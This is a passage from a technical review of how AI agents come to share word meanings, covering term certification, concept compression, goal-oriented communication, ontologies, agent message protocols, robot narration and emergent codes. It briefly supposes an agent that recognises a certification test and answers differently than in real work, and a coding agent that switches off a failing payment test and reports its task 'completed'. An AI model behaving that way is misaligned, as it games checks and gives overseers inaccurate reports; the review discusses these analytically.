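Schoenegger and colleagues state that the true contradiction rate of a certified word is at most τ, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They derive this from the Wilson formula, which is only an approximation. If two agents contradict each other on exactly 5% of cases, the chance of 52 comparisons without a contradiction is 0.95^52, or about 6.9%, which exceeds the stated limit of 5%. The chance falls below 5% only at 59 comparisons. At 100 comparisons the formula is conservative, since the same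 word passes only about 3.7% of the time. An exact binomial calculation would correct the error.

A bigger problem is that the chance of a bad word passing differs from the chance that a passing word is bad. Suppose an operator tests 100 words. On 90 of them the agents' true disagreement rate is just above the 5% limit, and on the other ten they never disagree. Four or five of the 90 will pass by luck and all ten good words will pass, so about three in ten certified words will be bad. The share of certified words that are bad depends on how well the agents agreed to begin with, which the operator does not know.

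The guarantee also applies to each word separately. If a decision uses ten certified words, each with a contradiction rate of 5%, and the errors are independent, the agents will disagree about at least one word roughly 40% of the time. As Schoenegger and colleagues note, two agents may pass the tests for "high" and "risk" but still differ on "high-risk", or use "sensitive" the same way for medical records but not for political posts. The operator can test such compounds and contexts separately, but this requires many more comparisons.

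An average rate can also hide disagreement on the cases that matter most. Suppose the policy agent would flag 4% of transactions as high-risk, and the execution agent would flag only a quarter of those. They contradict each other on 3% of transactions. Thirty contradictions in 1,000 comparisons give a bound of 0.040, so "high-risk" passes even though the execution agent misses three-quarters of the cases the policy agent would flag, as in the original example. The operator could instead fill the sample with severe and borderline cases, but the result would no longer describe the agents' everyday work.

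Neutral answers can also hide a mismatch. Suppose at least one agent gives a definite answer on 500 events, both do so on 60, and they agree on all 60. Coverage is 12% and the bound is 0.043, so the word passes, even though only one agent gave a definite answer on the other 440 events. A higher minimum for coverage would reject this word, but it would also exclude others.

Passing a finite test does not guarantee success on the next case. In an example from Achille and Soatto, a machine that has produced only correct digits of π may still produce a wrong one. Schoenegger and colleagues avoid this difficulty by claiming only a rate, and only for events like those in the sample. The certificate no longer applies if the work brings in other kinds of events. Achille and Soatto also show why a sample needs cases that the word does not fit. A learner who sees only multiples of six may conclude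 that the concept is "whole number", and no further multiple of six will correct the mistake.

The protocol also assumes that agents use words the same way in the test as in their work. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that to cheat, an agent would have to recognise the test, foresee its consequences, answer consistently and later switch back to its real usage. They think this is probably beyond current systems but ran no experiment on it. The assumption can also fail when an agent is not trying to cheat. For example, an agent shown one transaction at a time in the test may deny that a transaction is "high-risk", then call the same transaction "high-risk" in the middle of a long task with other instructions in view. The simulations cannot reveal this gap, because the same simulated policy produces the answers both in the test and afterwards. Checking a deployed agent for it would require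 comparing its test answers with how it sorts cases during real work.

A certificate that two agents use a word the same way does not show that people use it that way too. Both agents could agree on what "high-risk" means while the compliance officer who relies on them means something else by it. The officer could take one agent's place in the test, but certifying 200 words would then take at least 10,400 human judgements.

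### Concepts as ways of compressing experience

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* compares concepts by how they divide an agent's experience, which it represents as a string. A concept is one part of such a division, and each part must be recoverable from the whole string and the other parts. For example, someone who has a whole video of a cat, and everything in it except the cat, can work out which part is the cat.

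Many divisions meet this condition, so the paper ranks them by length of description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly do not. If A and B are the two parts of an experience I, the excess information of the division is

Δ = K(A) + K(B) − K(I)

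This is the extra length needed to describe the parts separately instead of together. Dividing the video into the cat and the background should add little. Dividing it into odd and even columns of pixels would add a lot, because both descriptions would have to include the same cat. New experience joins whichever concept can describe it in fewer bits, so the boundaries of concepts can move. Two concepts can also merge, as the morning star and the evening star did when astronomers recognised both as Venus.

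One agent can pass a concept to another by sending a small seed, such as an outline of the cat in the first frame of a video. If the second agent uses the same procedure, it can follow the cat through the remaining frames. The paper proves that the complexities of the seeds for the two parts must add up to at least the division's excess information, apart from a small logarithmic term. Suppose the shortest description of a video takes 1,000,000 bits, that of the cat 300,000 and that of the background 700,500. The two parts together take 500 bits more than the whole, and this is the excess, so seeds totaling 100 bits could not identify this division. A concept that another agent can rebuild from a short message must therefore divide experience cleanly, with little excess. The theorem does not guarantee that every clean division has a short seed.

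On this account, the coding agent with its own way of sorting failures might need to send only a few typical cases. But no program can calculate K for every string, so agents would have to compare approximate descriptions. The paper suggests using a language model, which assigns a probability to each successive piece of text. A piece with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode. To sort a new failure report, an agent could place examples from each existing group before it in turn and choose the group that lets the report be encoded in the fewest bits. Two agents would need the same model, formatting and procedure to be sure of rebuilding the same concept.

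A short description doesn't guarantee a useful concept. A division that puts the whole video in one part and nothing in the other has almost no excess. The paper relies on competition between concepts, with limited computing power, to avoid such divisions. It reports no experiment in which one agent rebuilds another's concept. Its theorem applies to a single body of experience, but the programmer and the agent have different experiences. The paper proposes a public server where agents could register, rebuild and challenge one another's concepts, like a written ontology whose entries are procedures.

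### Reaching a goal without a shared language

Both of these approaches require some agreement in advance. Agents that take the certification test must already understand "assent" and "dissent", and an agent that receives a seed must already know what to do with it. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) ask whether two parties can communicate without it. They imagine Alice, an extraterrestrial, exchanging strings of bits with Bob on Earth. If Alice swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", and also of "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise", the conversation might still make perfect sense to both of them. Shared pictures would expose the swap, but Alice and Bob have only the bits. Juba and Sudan therefore count a conversation as successful if Bob gets what he wants from it.

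Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no problem that is too hard for him but not for Alice. He tries possible programs for interpreting her messages, gradually giving each more time to run, and uses each to seek a proof that he can check himself. A wrong interpretation will almost never yield a valid proof of a false answer, so Bob can discard the programs that fail. Juba and Sudan prove that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. For problems outside PSPACE, if the range of possible languages is sufficiently broad, then for every Bob there is some Alice who could help someone else but fails to help him. In this setting, Bob can overcome misunderstanding only on problems whose answers he can check.

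Alice must also be helpful, meaning that a partner with Bob's limited computing power could still get the answer from her, whatever messages the two have already exchanged. This excludes an Alice who reverses her answers according to private coin tosses, and one who stops cooperating for good after a single meaningless message. Juba and Sudan point out that Bob's success does not show that he has learnt her language.

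*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends the result from hard problems to goals in general. In its model, a user seeks help from a server, and a referee who observes the state of the world decides whether the user has reached the goal. The paper compares this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "slab!" and an assistant who brings one. A more modern case is a computer that does not know which file format a printer accepts. It can try one format after another and check what comes out.

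For this to work, the server must be able to help some user, and the user needs a reliable way to sense progress. This check must be safe, meaning the user eventually gets a negative signal if there is no progress. It must also be viable, meaning some way of communicating with the server reaches the goal and keeps giving positive signals. In the shop, checking only that no test fails would be unsafe, because switching off the payment test also gives a positive signal. The proof assumes a safe check, but whether a deployed agent has one depends on the agent and its task.

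Goldreich and colleagues prove that the search can be very long, using servers that respond only to messages beginning with a password. If the goal cannot be reached without a server, then for any user and any password length of ℓ bits, some password causes the user to make at least 2^((ℓ − 3)/2) errors before succeeding. For a 43-bit password, which is shorter than a six-letter word in the usual encoding, that is more than a million errors. Achille and Soatto describe a similar method, in which a learner works through a list of all possible concepts. They note that no other method is faster for every concept, but they call this one "utterly useless in practice".

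Prior knowledge can shorten the search. Goldreich and colleagues recommend trying the formats the user thinks most likely first, so that a correct first guess adds no delay. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) acknowledge that inefficiency is a main criticism of the earlier results and try to remedy it through compatible beliefs between the two parties. Language-model agents start with a lot of this kind of knowledge because they already share English and many programming conventions. The password result describes the worst case, so it does not predict how long two such agents would take to settle a disagreement over "flaky".

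Goldreich and colleagues do not recommend implementing their general method. Its guarantee mainly suits tasks that repeat without end, where a limited number of failures is acceptable. That might suit a printer that can waste a few pages, but not a shop whose agents could charge customers twice while working out what a message meant. Two of their other results are more useful here. They show that it helps if the user can reset the server after a failed attempt, and if the user can practise on small cases whose outcome does not matter. An agent unsure what a colleague means by "flaky" could similarly try its best guess in a disposable copy of the shop, then check whether a double click on "pay" still produces two charges.

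## Systems built on written vocabularies

An agent may need many attempts to discover what a colleague means by "flaky". Engineers can avoid this by writing the meaning down beforehand, and since the early 1990s researchers have built message languages, planners and robots on written vocabularies. Unlike an argument, a working system shows that a method can succeed in its own domain once every detail is specified. The method may still fail in open-ended work, where new kinds of cases keep arriving that nobody has listed words for.

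### Ontologies

In AI, an ontology is a written, machine-readable list of the concepts and relations that a group of systems shares. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) defines it as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", where a conceptualization is a simplified view of part of the world. Each entry pairs a name with an explanation in ordinary language for people and axioms for machines. Axioms are logical statements that any correct use of the name must satisfy.

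One of Gruber's examples is the relation "connects", for models of engineered devices:

a connects to b ⇒ a and b are both components, and neither is part of the other

The arrow means "implies". Software can use this axiom to reject a claim that an engine connects to one of its own pistons. But the arrow runs only one way, so two programs could obey the axiom while one applies "connects" to parts that touch and the other only to parts that exchange electricity. A two-way arrow would not fix this, because any two separate components would then count as connected. A definition that picks out the right pairs needs further relations, which somebody must also define.

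In the shop, an entry for "flaky" could require the log to contain at least one pass and one failure of the test on the same code. Simple software could then catch the error if an agent called a test flaky after five failures in five runs. The entry would not determine whether the fault lay in the test or in the shop.

Gruber says a system commits to a shared ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the definitions, whatever it uses internally. This guarantees consistency but not completeness, so a planner that uses "resource" correctly may still be unable to answer many questions about resources. Gruber also built Ontolingua, a program that translates one set of definitions into the formats of several existing reasoning systems, some of which can express less than others. When Ontolingua reaches a sentence it cannot translate, it alerts the user and continues, so the receiving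 system gets a word with only part of its definition. Ontolingua showed that such translation is feasible, but Gruber still called the usefulness of common ontologies a hypothesis and left open how groups of people could agree on the concepts.

### Messages with labelled parts

According to Gruber, systems that exchange knowledge need conventions for the notation, for the exchange of messages, and for the content. The agent message languages of the 1990s gave each of these a labelled place. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *Agent Communication Languages*, survey the field. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research programme of the US defence department. FIPA-ACL came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, which based it largely on a language from France Télécom. In KQML, the coding agent could report to the agent that releases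 new versions of the shop as follows:

```
(tell
  :sender    coding-agent
  :receiver  release-agent
  :language  KIF
  :ontology  shop-tests
  :content   "(flaky payment-test)")
```

The word "tell" is the act, and marks the content as an assertion. Replacing it with "ask-if" would make the same content a question. The language field names the notation used for the content, here a logical one that Ontolingua also reads. The ontology field names the list that defines "flaky", and the content field holds the claim. Because these parts are separate, a receiver that has never seen the "shop-tests" ontology can still recognise the message as an assertion. FIPA-ACL, whose messages have much the same fields, includes a "not-understood" act for replying in such cases.

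The designers of FIPA-ACL also defined the acts formally. An agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it, intends the other to believe it, and does not think the other already has a view on it. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objects that definitions like this do not suit most systems of independently built agents, because nobody can determine those agents' beliefs and intentions in a uniform way. One agent may store a list labelled "beliefs" while another contains only numerical weights, and an inspector has no agreed method for checking whether the second believes that the payment test is flaky. If a conversation between them goes wrong, the definitions provide no way to tell which agent violated the standard.

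The definition of "inform" is also too strict for ordinary conversation. Two agents that have just agreed on a price could not restate it to close the deal, since each thinks the other already knows it. People often repeat things this way to establish common ground.

One reply to the objection is to build agents whose beliefs people can inspect. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews agents that store beliefs, goals and intentions as explicit symbols and reason over them to choose each action. A log preserves these symbols, so the agent can later explain that it opened a window because it believed someone was outside. This explanation is likely to be faithful, since the program used the stored belief to make the choice. But the method helps only people who can open the log and trust the builder's labels. It also doesn't transfer to language-model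 agents, which have no stored list of beliefs that determines what they do.

Singh proposes defining the acts by social commitments instead, because these are public. For example, when the coding agent tells the release agent that the payment test is flaky, it could be committing itself to the claim that a log shows the test both passing and failing. Anyone with access to the log can check that claim without having to work out what the agent believes. The check catches false reports of recorded events, but it doesn't catch an agent that misstates its reasons.

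Fixed acts also caused practical problems. By the late 1990s KQML had split into dialects, and agents from different vendors could not communicate. Developers often replaced the other acts with variants of "tell". Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, argues that a single standard meaning rarely suits diverse applications, and that developers add further meanings without documenting them. This is an experienced researcher's judgement rather than a count of systems, but the history of KQML fits it. He recommends that each application define its own acts in terms of commitments. Under this approach, however, two applications with different acts again need a translation.

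### What newer protocols leave to ordinary language

Two protocols for language-model agents do not require an ontology. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects a model to tools such as databases and test runners. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents hand tasks to one another. Both specify in detail how software should format and deliver messages, but leave most words for people and models to interpret. The comparison below uses their 2025 versions.

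| | KQML | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | A labelled word such as "tell" | A fixed command, such as one that calls a tool | No label; the receiver infers it from the message |
| Notation | Whichever language the message names | Structured data, with a schema for each tool's inputs | Text, files or structured data |
| Meaning of domain words | The ontology that the message names | A description of each tool in ordinary language | A description of each agent's skills in ordinary language |

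A schema lists the inputs that a tool accepts and can limit a field to certain values. If the field "result" allows only "passed", "failed" and "flaky", software will reject the misspelling "flakey" but accept "flaky" for a test that failed every time. MCP also lets whoever provides a tool mark it as read-only or destructive. Under the specification, these marks are hints, and client software must treat them as untrusted unless the provider is trusted. In both cases, the receiver cannot tell from the message alone whether the label is accurate.

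A2A does define a small vocabulary for a task's progress, including "working", "input required", "completed" and "failed". Every agent that follows the protocol can recognise a report that a task is "completed", but the agent doing the work decides when the word applies. The coding agent could mark the tax work "completed" with the payment test switched off. Developers could add an ontology or a list of certified terms like those of Schoenegger and colleagues as an extension to A2A, but the basic protocol requires neither.

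The designers of the 1990s had less choice, because their programs could not interpret a paragraph of English. Burgess describes a trade-off between small and broad vocabularies. Each word in a small vocabulary can have a precise meaning, provided that both sides have calibrated their interpretations to the same version, but they can express little with it. A broad vocabulary allows explanation and paraphrase, but the two sides may have to talk for some time before they agree on what their words mean. His example of a small vocabulary is a home assistant that fails on "Turn the light off and close the blinds" because its designers prepared it only for single commands.

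Alternatively, each system can keep its own concepts and translate them when it communicates. van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) designed a communication language for teams of people and military machines. Components called semantic anchors map the concepts in a machine's control software to this language and back. The prototype lets a person direct a swarm of surveillance drones in a simulator, which shows that the parts work together. A new machine with different internal concepts would need new anchors.

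### Explaining a plan in the user's terms

A mapping of this kind is harder to build when the machine's concepts are not written down. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) notes that many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail the system mentioned earlier, whose explanations use concepts that the user supplies.

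When the user proposes an alternative to the system's plan, the system can simulate the alternative to determine whether one of its actions fails or whether it works but is less efficient. However, the system has no way to state the reason in the user's terms.

One test case is a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box through a small warehouse to a target. In this version, a push fails unless the player has turned on a switch. Suppose the user asks why the agent doesn't push the box straight away. A program called a classifier has already learnt from the user's examples to detect each concept in the game's internal data.

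Suppose three of the user's concepts are absent when the push fails: "switch on", "wall on the left" and "empty space above". Any of them could be the missing condition. The system then samples similar situations in which a push succeeds, and discards every concept that is absent from any of them. The first sample has no wall on the left, which rules out "wall on the left". The second has a wall above the player, which rules out "empty space above". "Switch on" is present in both, so the system explains that the push failed because the switch was not on.

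A concept could also survive by luck, so the system estimates how likely it is to be a real condition. Let q be the probability before any samples, and let f be the share of all situations in which the concept is present. If the concept is present in all of n successful pushes, the probability becomes

q / (q + (1 − q)·fⁿ)

This simple form assumes independent samples and classifiers that make no mistakes. A real condition must be present in every successful push, whereas an irrelevant concept that is present in a fraction f of all situations is present in all n successful pushes with probability fⁿ. If the switch is on in 40% of all situations and the initial probability q that this is a real condition is 0.5, the probability rises to 0.86 after two successful pushes and 0.99 after five. For a concept that is present in 95% of situations, five successful pushes raise it only to 0.56.

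Classifiers make mistakes, and in some of the tests a missed detection eliminated the correct condition. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore use a version that lowers a concept's probability when it seems to be absent, and discards the concept only if the probability falls below 1%. If the classifier for "switch on" is wrong 1% of the time in each direction, one apparent absence after five detections lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.60, and three more detections raise it to 0.96.

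If the system discards every concept, it reports that the user's list is incomplete, but it will not always detect an incomplete list. Suppose the list lacks the real condition but includes an irrelevant concept that is absent from the failed push and present in 99.9% of situations. Even with a perfect classifier, that concept has a 61% chance of surviving 500 samples. The system would then offer it as the explanation with a probability of 0.62, the same figure it would give a real condition that is equally common.

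The system gives no explanation when its confidence is below an adjustable minimum, but a high minimum also blocks correct explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues tested four failing alternatives in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system identified the right condition each time, but its confidence averaged only about 0.50 for three of the four, because conditions such as not being on a rope hold almost everywhere in the game.

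When the user's alternative would work but costs more than the agent's plan, the system looks for statements that give an action's minimum cost when certain concepts are present. In another version of Sokoban, a push costs 10 with the switch off and 1 with it on. Suppose the agent's plan costs 14, and the user's alternative takes three moves, which cost 1 each, and two pushes with the switch off. The statement that each such push costs at least 10 explains the agent's preference, because it puts the alternative's total at 23 or more. The system first tries one concept per step and allows more only if the total does not exceed the cost of the agent's plan. If no combination is enough, it again reports that the list is incomplete.

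The search found the correct condition or cost in every case the researchers tried. The games made this work much easier by storing the exact position of every object. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers chose the concepts themselves. For Sokoban, they asked 13 graduate students for concepts, discarded four whose descriptions they could not understand, and wrote scripts to find examples of the rest. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average. A script for "badly written test" would be much harder to write, because the shop's files do not record which tests are badly written.

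The user studies also involved graduate students. In the first, 19 of 20 participants found an explanation that named the missing condition more useful than a shorter one that only pointed out the failed action. For cost explanations, the paper's main table gives 16 out of 20, but its appendix gives 14. The difference matters because a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time if people had no preference. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations at 3.5 out of 5 for conditions and 3.2 for costs.

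In the second study, participants themselves played the Sokoban game with the switch. They first learnt five concepts and took a quiz on them, so the vocabulary was already shared when the game began. Whenever they tried an action that could not work, they saw an explanation. The 23 who received explanations in words finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas an AI player would attend to. This is good evidence that naming a missing condition helps more than highlighting a region that contains it, at least in a small puzzle with one hidden rule.

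The method assumes that the agent reasons correctly about its own internal model of the task. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that without this assumption, an explanation could lead people to place undeserved trust in the agent. They see less of a problem when the aim is only to explain why one plan is better than another, regardless of how the agent arrived at its plan.

### Robots that narrate their routes

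Explaining past experience requires more than comparing two plans, because the listener may not know what happened. CoBot, a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University, carries objects and accompanies visitors through three connected buildings, and people who meet it in a corridor cannot see where it has been. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) describes software that turns the robot's routes into English, with three settings to suit different listeners.

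| Setting | What it controls | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Coordinates; distances and angles; left and right turns; named rooms and corridors |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around a landmark |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | One overall statement; one statement per floor; an account of each stretch |

The software labels the route with words from the chosen vocabulary, trims it to the chosen area, divides it into segments, and fills in a sentence template for each segment. For someone who walked with the robot on one floor, it produced "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." For a researcher, it described the same journey in seven steps, from an office on the third floor through a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, a kitchen and another corridor to an office on the seventh floor.

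To test the software, Rosenthal and colleagues generated 36 narrations for each of 24 routes and counted the words. Detailed narrations averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and overall statements averaged 10 to 18. This confirms that the settings change the text as intended. They did not test whether listeners understood the narrations or found them useful.

The templates also show how easily a written vocabulary can blur a distinction. The designers treated "visited" and "passed" as synonyms, so the software chooses between them at random to avoid repetition when the robot goes by a room. But someone waiting for a delivery would take "I visited the kitchen" to mean that the robot went in. Counting words could not have revealed this problem.

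A larger limitation is that the software narrates the planned route and does not distinguish completed journeys from upcoming ones. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late, but none of the templates they describe has a place for a reason. Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, uses a journey along Fifth Avenue to distinguish description from explanation. Saying which way one came is a description, and adding that it was the shortest path makes it an explanation.

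Selvaraj also calls the original method unscalable, because people had to link the robot's data to words by hand. As a first remedy, he trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor the robot had reached by elevator. The network made no mistakes on new test images. This automates one kind of label, but each new building would require new training images.

Later systems narrate from recordings instead of plans. *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues) describes a humanoid robot that recounts its kitchen tasks from a stored record of past episodes, again with adjustable detail. RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024), uses a language model to turn a robot's varied sensor data into a narrative without needing a template for every event. In tests, it outperformed earlier methods and let people help a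 robot recover from failures more efficiently. But a language model's wording is harder to check because no fixed rule links it to the data. A reader who doubts CoBot's "I took the elevator" can trace the phrase to a labelled point on the map, while checking a language model's sentence requires comparing it with the recording.

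## Experiments in which agents choose how to communicate

People chose the words for KQML messages and for CoBot's accounts of its routes. In the experiments in this section, nobody supplies a vocabulary, and agents use whatever signals help them succeed at a task. Researchers can change one condition at a time and measure whether communication succeeded, even if no person can read the messages. Most of the tasks are small and artificial, so the results are better evidence of what agents can do than of what they usually do in practice.

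### Codes learnt under reward

Many of these experiments use a referential game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A sender and a receiver see the same few pictures, but only the sender knows which one is the target. The sender transmits one or more symbols that start with no meaning, and the receiver picks a picture. If the receiver picks the target, both agents get a reward, and training makes those choices more likely. Suppose the sender happens to transmit symbol 7 for a dog, and the receiver happens to pick the dog. After thousands of rounds, 7 may mean "dog" for this pair, while another pair may settle on 12.

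In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used a version with questions and answers. One agent sees an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. The other agent, the questioner, cannot see the object but has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The two exchange single symbols for two rounds before the questioner guesses. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

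When each agent had 64 symbols, the two agents solved every training case but only 25.6% of the new ones. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, like a catalogue number. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. This code had no symbols for objects that weren't in the training cases.

Kottur and colleagues then allowed only three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, one for each attribute and each value. The agents still did not use them as words for colours and shapes. The same answer symbol meant different things in different rounds, and success on new cases rose only to 38.5%. The symbols took on steady meanings after the researchers cut the answers to four symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The agents then used "X" to ask for the colour and "Y" to ask for the shape, while "1" meant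 blue in reply to X and triangle in reply to Y. Success on new cases reached 74.4%. The percentages are rough because the researchers held back only about 13 objects for testing, but the differences between them are large. A perfect score on familiar cases was therefore no evidence that the agents had separate words for separate concepts.

Agents that start with a human language can also lose it, which researchers call language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one network to translate French into English and another to translate English into German. They then trained the two together and rewarded them only for the final German translation. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score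 fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

Most of the improvement did not depend on drift. When Lee and colleagues left the first network unchanged and trained only the second, the German score still rose to 22.37, about three-quarters of the full gain. They also added a reward for English to which a separate language model assigned a high probability. This raised the English score to 21.63, but a sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning. In their example, a sender that should report two elephants and a lion could transmit "democracy is a political system" and still earn the reward.

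To tie the messages to their meaning, Lee and colleagues used photographs with human captions. They rewarded the sender when a separate network could match its English to the photograph that the French sentence described. Combined with the language-model reward, this brought the English score to 23.65 and the German score to 27.87. When the language model was also trained on image captions, the English score reached 26.24, close to its starting value. Staying close to human descriptions therefore improved the translations as well as keeping them readable. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) found that a reward for caption-like language still allowed more drift than its own method, in which an agent repeatedly imitates a copy of itself that has practised the task.

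### Translating a learnt code

Once a code exists, researchers can try to translate it. They have no bilingual texts to learn from, so Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, compared what messages lead a listener to believe. Let x_a be what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. After a message z, the listener's belief is a probability for each thing the speaker might be seeing, written p(x_a | z, x_b). The best translation of z is the human phrase z′ that gives the smallest average value of

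D = Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) · ln [p(x_a | z, x_b) / p(x_a | z′, x_b)]

The sum is over everything the speaker might be seeing, and the average is over the situations in which the messages occur. D is zero if the two messages produce the same belief. Suppose an agent's message implies a 90% chance that a car is at the north entrance and a 10% chance that it is at the south entrance. If "at the top" implies 80% and 20%, D is about 0.04. If "waiting" implies 50% and 50%, D is about 0.37, so "at the top" is the better translation.

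Andreas and colleagues chose translations that match beliefs, rather than ones that make the listener act correctly, because they wanted people to understand the agents. In their example, one language has a name for every shape, while the other can only say that a shape has few sides or many. The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" might get the right lever pulled, but the listener would then believe something false about the shape. Andreas and colleagues also proved that if rewards range from 0 to 1 and D is the average difference in belief, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in reward by relying on the translation. This limit is loose, since it still allows a loss of 0.28 when D = 0.04 and guarantees nothing once D reaches 0.5.

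They tested the method on a game in which two cars must cross a junction without seeing each other. The human phrases came from nearly 400 games between paid volunteers. A simulated human listener read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the sender had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for randomly chosen phrases and 77% for messages people had written. The translations therefore improved on random phrases by about a quarter as much as human messages did. In a simpler game about colours, translated messages worked slightly better than human ones. Translation is probably easier when people already talk about the features that matter in the game, as they do with colours.

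### Asking language models for a shorter language

Language models start an experiment with a large vocabulary of human words. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) ran referential games with models that process pictures and text. Each round used ten pictures, and the researchers gave the models instructions but no further training. In one condition, the sender described the target in ordinary English. In another, it first wrote a small dictionary for the ten pictures and then used it to describe the target.

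When descriptions of flag pictures were about ten characters long, a pair of GPT-4o agents found the target 89% of the time with the invented language and 79% with English. Each figure comes from 300 rounds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The dictionary for one set of flags included "Twinstar", for two green stars on a striped background. GPT-4o also coined words without being asked, but almost only when it had to describe a picture in one word. Under that limit, 46% of its words for flags were new, and its words for photographs included "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat". Another model, Qwen2-VL, coined none.

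The character count overstates the gain in efficiency because it leaves out the dictionary. GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged 10.6 entries for ten pictures, or about one label per picture. The labels were much like the catalogue numbers in Kottur's game, and ten new pictures would need a new dictionary. Carmeli and colleagues report a consistent advantage for flags and photographs, but not for computer-made scenes containing several geometric objects. In those scenes, GPT-4o sometimes defined words using other words in the dictionary, such as "snarp" for a "zorp" (a matt cylinder) close to a "plok" (a small cube). A dictionary like this could save more characters than it adds in long work on the same material, such as a month of repairs to one online shop.

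Outsiders generally find such codes hard to read. Fifteen people without the dictionary identified 43% of flags from one-word messages, compared with 85% from English descriptions of up to five words. A code's readability may depend on the partners an agent practises with. Carmeli and colleagues cite Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), who found that games between people and language models led to more human-like conventions than games between models alone.

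### Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

Carmeli's receivers could read the sender's dictionary, but agents from different companies may have to work together before they have agreed on anything. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They used nine small games and told the agents to choose actions that would work with partners they did not know.

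In one of the games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share all rewards, gaining 10 for a correct guess and losing 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, or remove a wall for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. Bob can always guess correctly from the light if he and Alice both take "on" to mean cat, or both take it to mean dog, but the game gives them no reason to prefer either convention.

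If Bob interprets the light as Alice intended with probability p, and then guesses, the expected reward is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

With no convention, the probability p that Bob reads the light as Alice intends is 0.5, and the expected reward is zero. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so Alice should use the light only if she is more than 75% sure how Bob will read it.

Most of the leading models in the study used the light anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, then chose "on" for cat because action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said the natural convention was "on" for dog. Gemini coordinated with itself because it made the same arbitrary choice each time.

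Hayler and colleagues also told models that their partner was an identical copy, which should have helped any model with a stable idea of what is natural. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from it. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue", or translating the game into German, also changed what models did, although the rewards stayed the same. Greater general ability does not reliably solve the problem. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the original game correctly, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

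The meanings of words can help agents coordinate. In a game where players had to infer a partner's intention from the features of cards, models that chose one move at a time matched human scores. But meaning can also conflict with other good reasons for a choice. In another game, two agents had to choose the same lever. One lever gave the highest reward, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow on it. Hayler and colleagues asked models to write complete programs to play this game. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest reward. Either rule would succeed if everyone used it, but the models had no shared way to decide between them, so pairs of programs often failed.

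As a partial remedy, the researchers gave all agents the same short set of written principles. Before acting, an agent had to check whether the action relied on a convention that it could swap for an equivalent one, and avoid the action if so. With these principles, models in the cat and dog game consistently removed the wall. The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles helped models that wrote whole programs much less. They also made some agents so cautious that they kept taking the safe option in games where they had time to establish a convention by trial and error.

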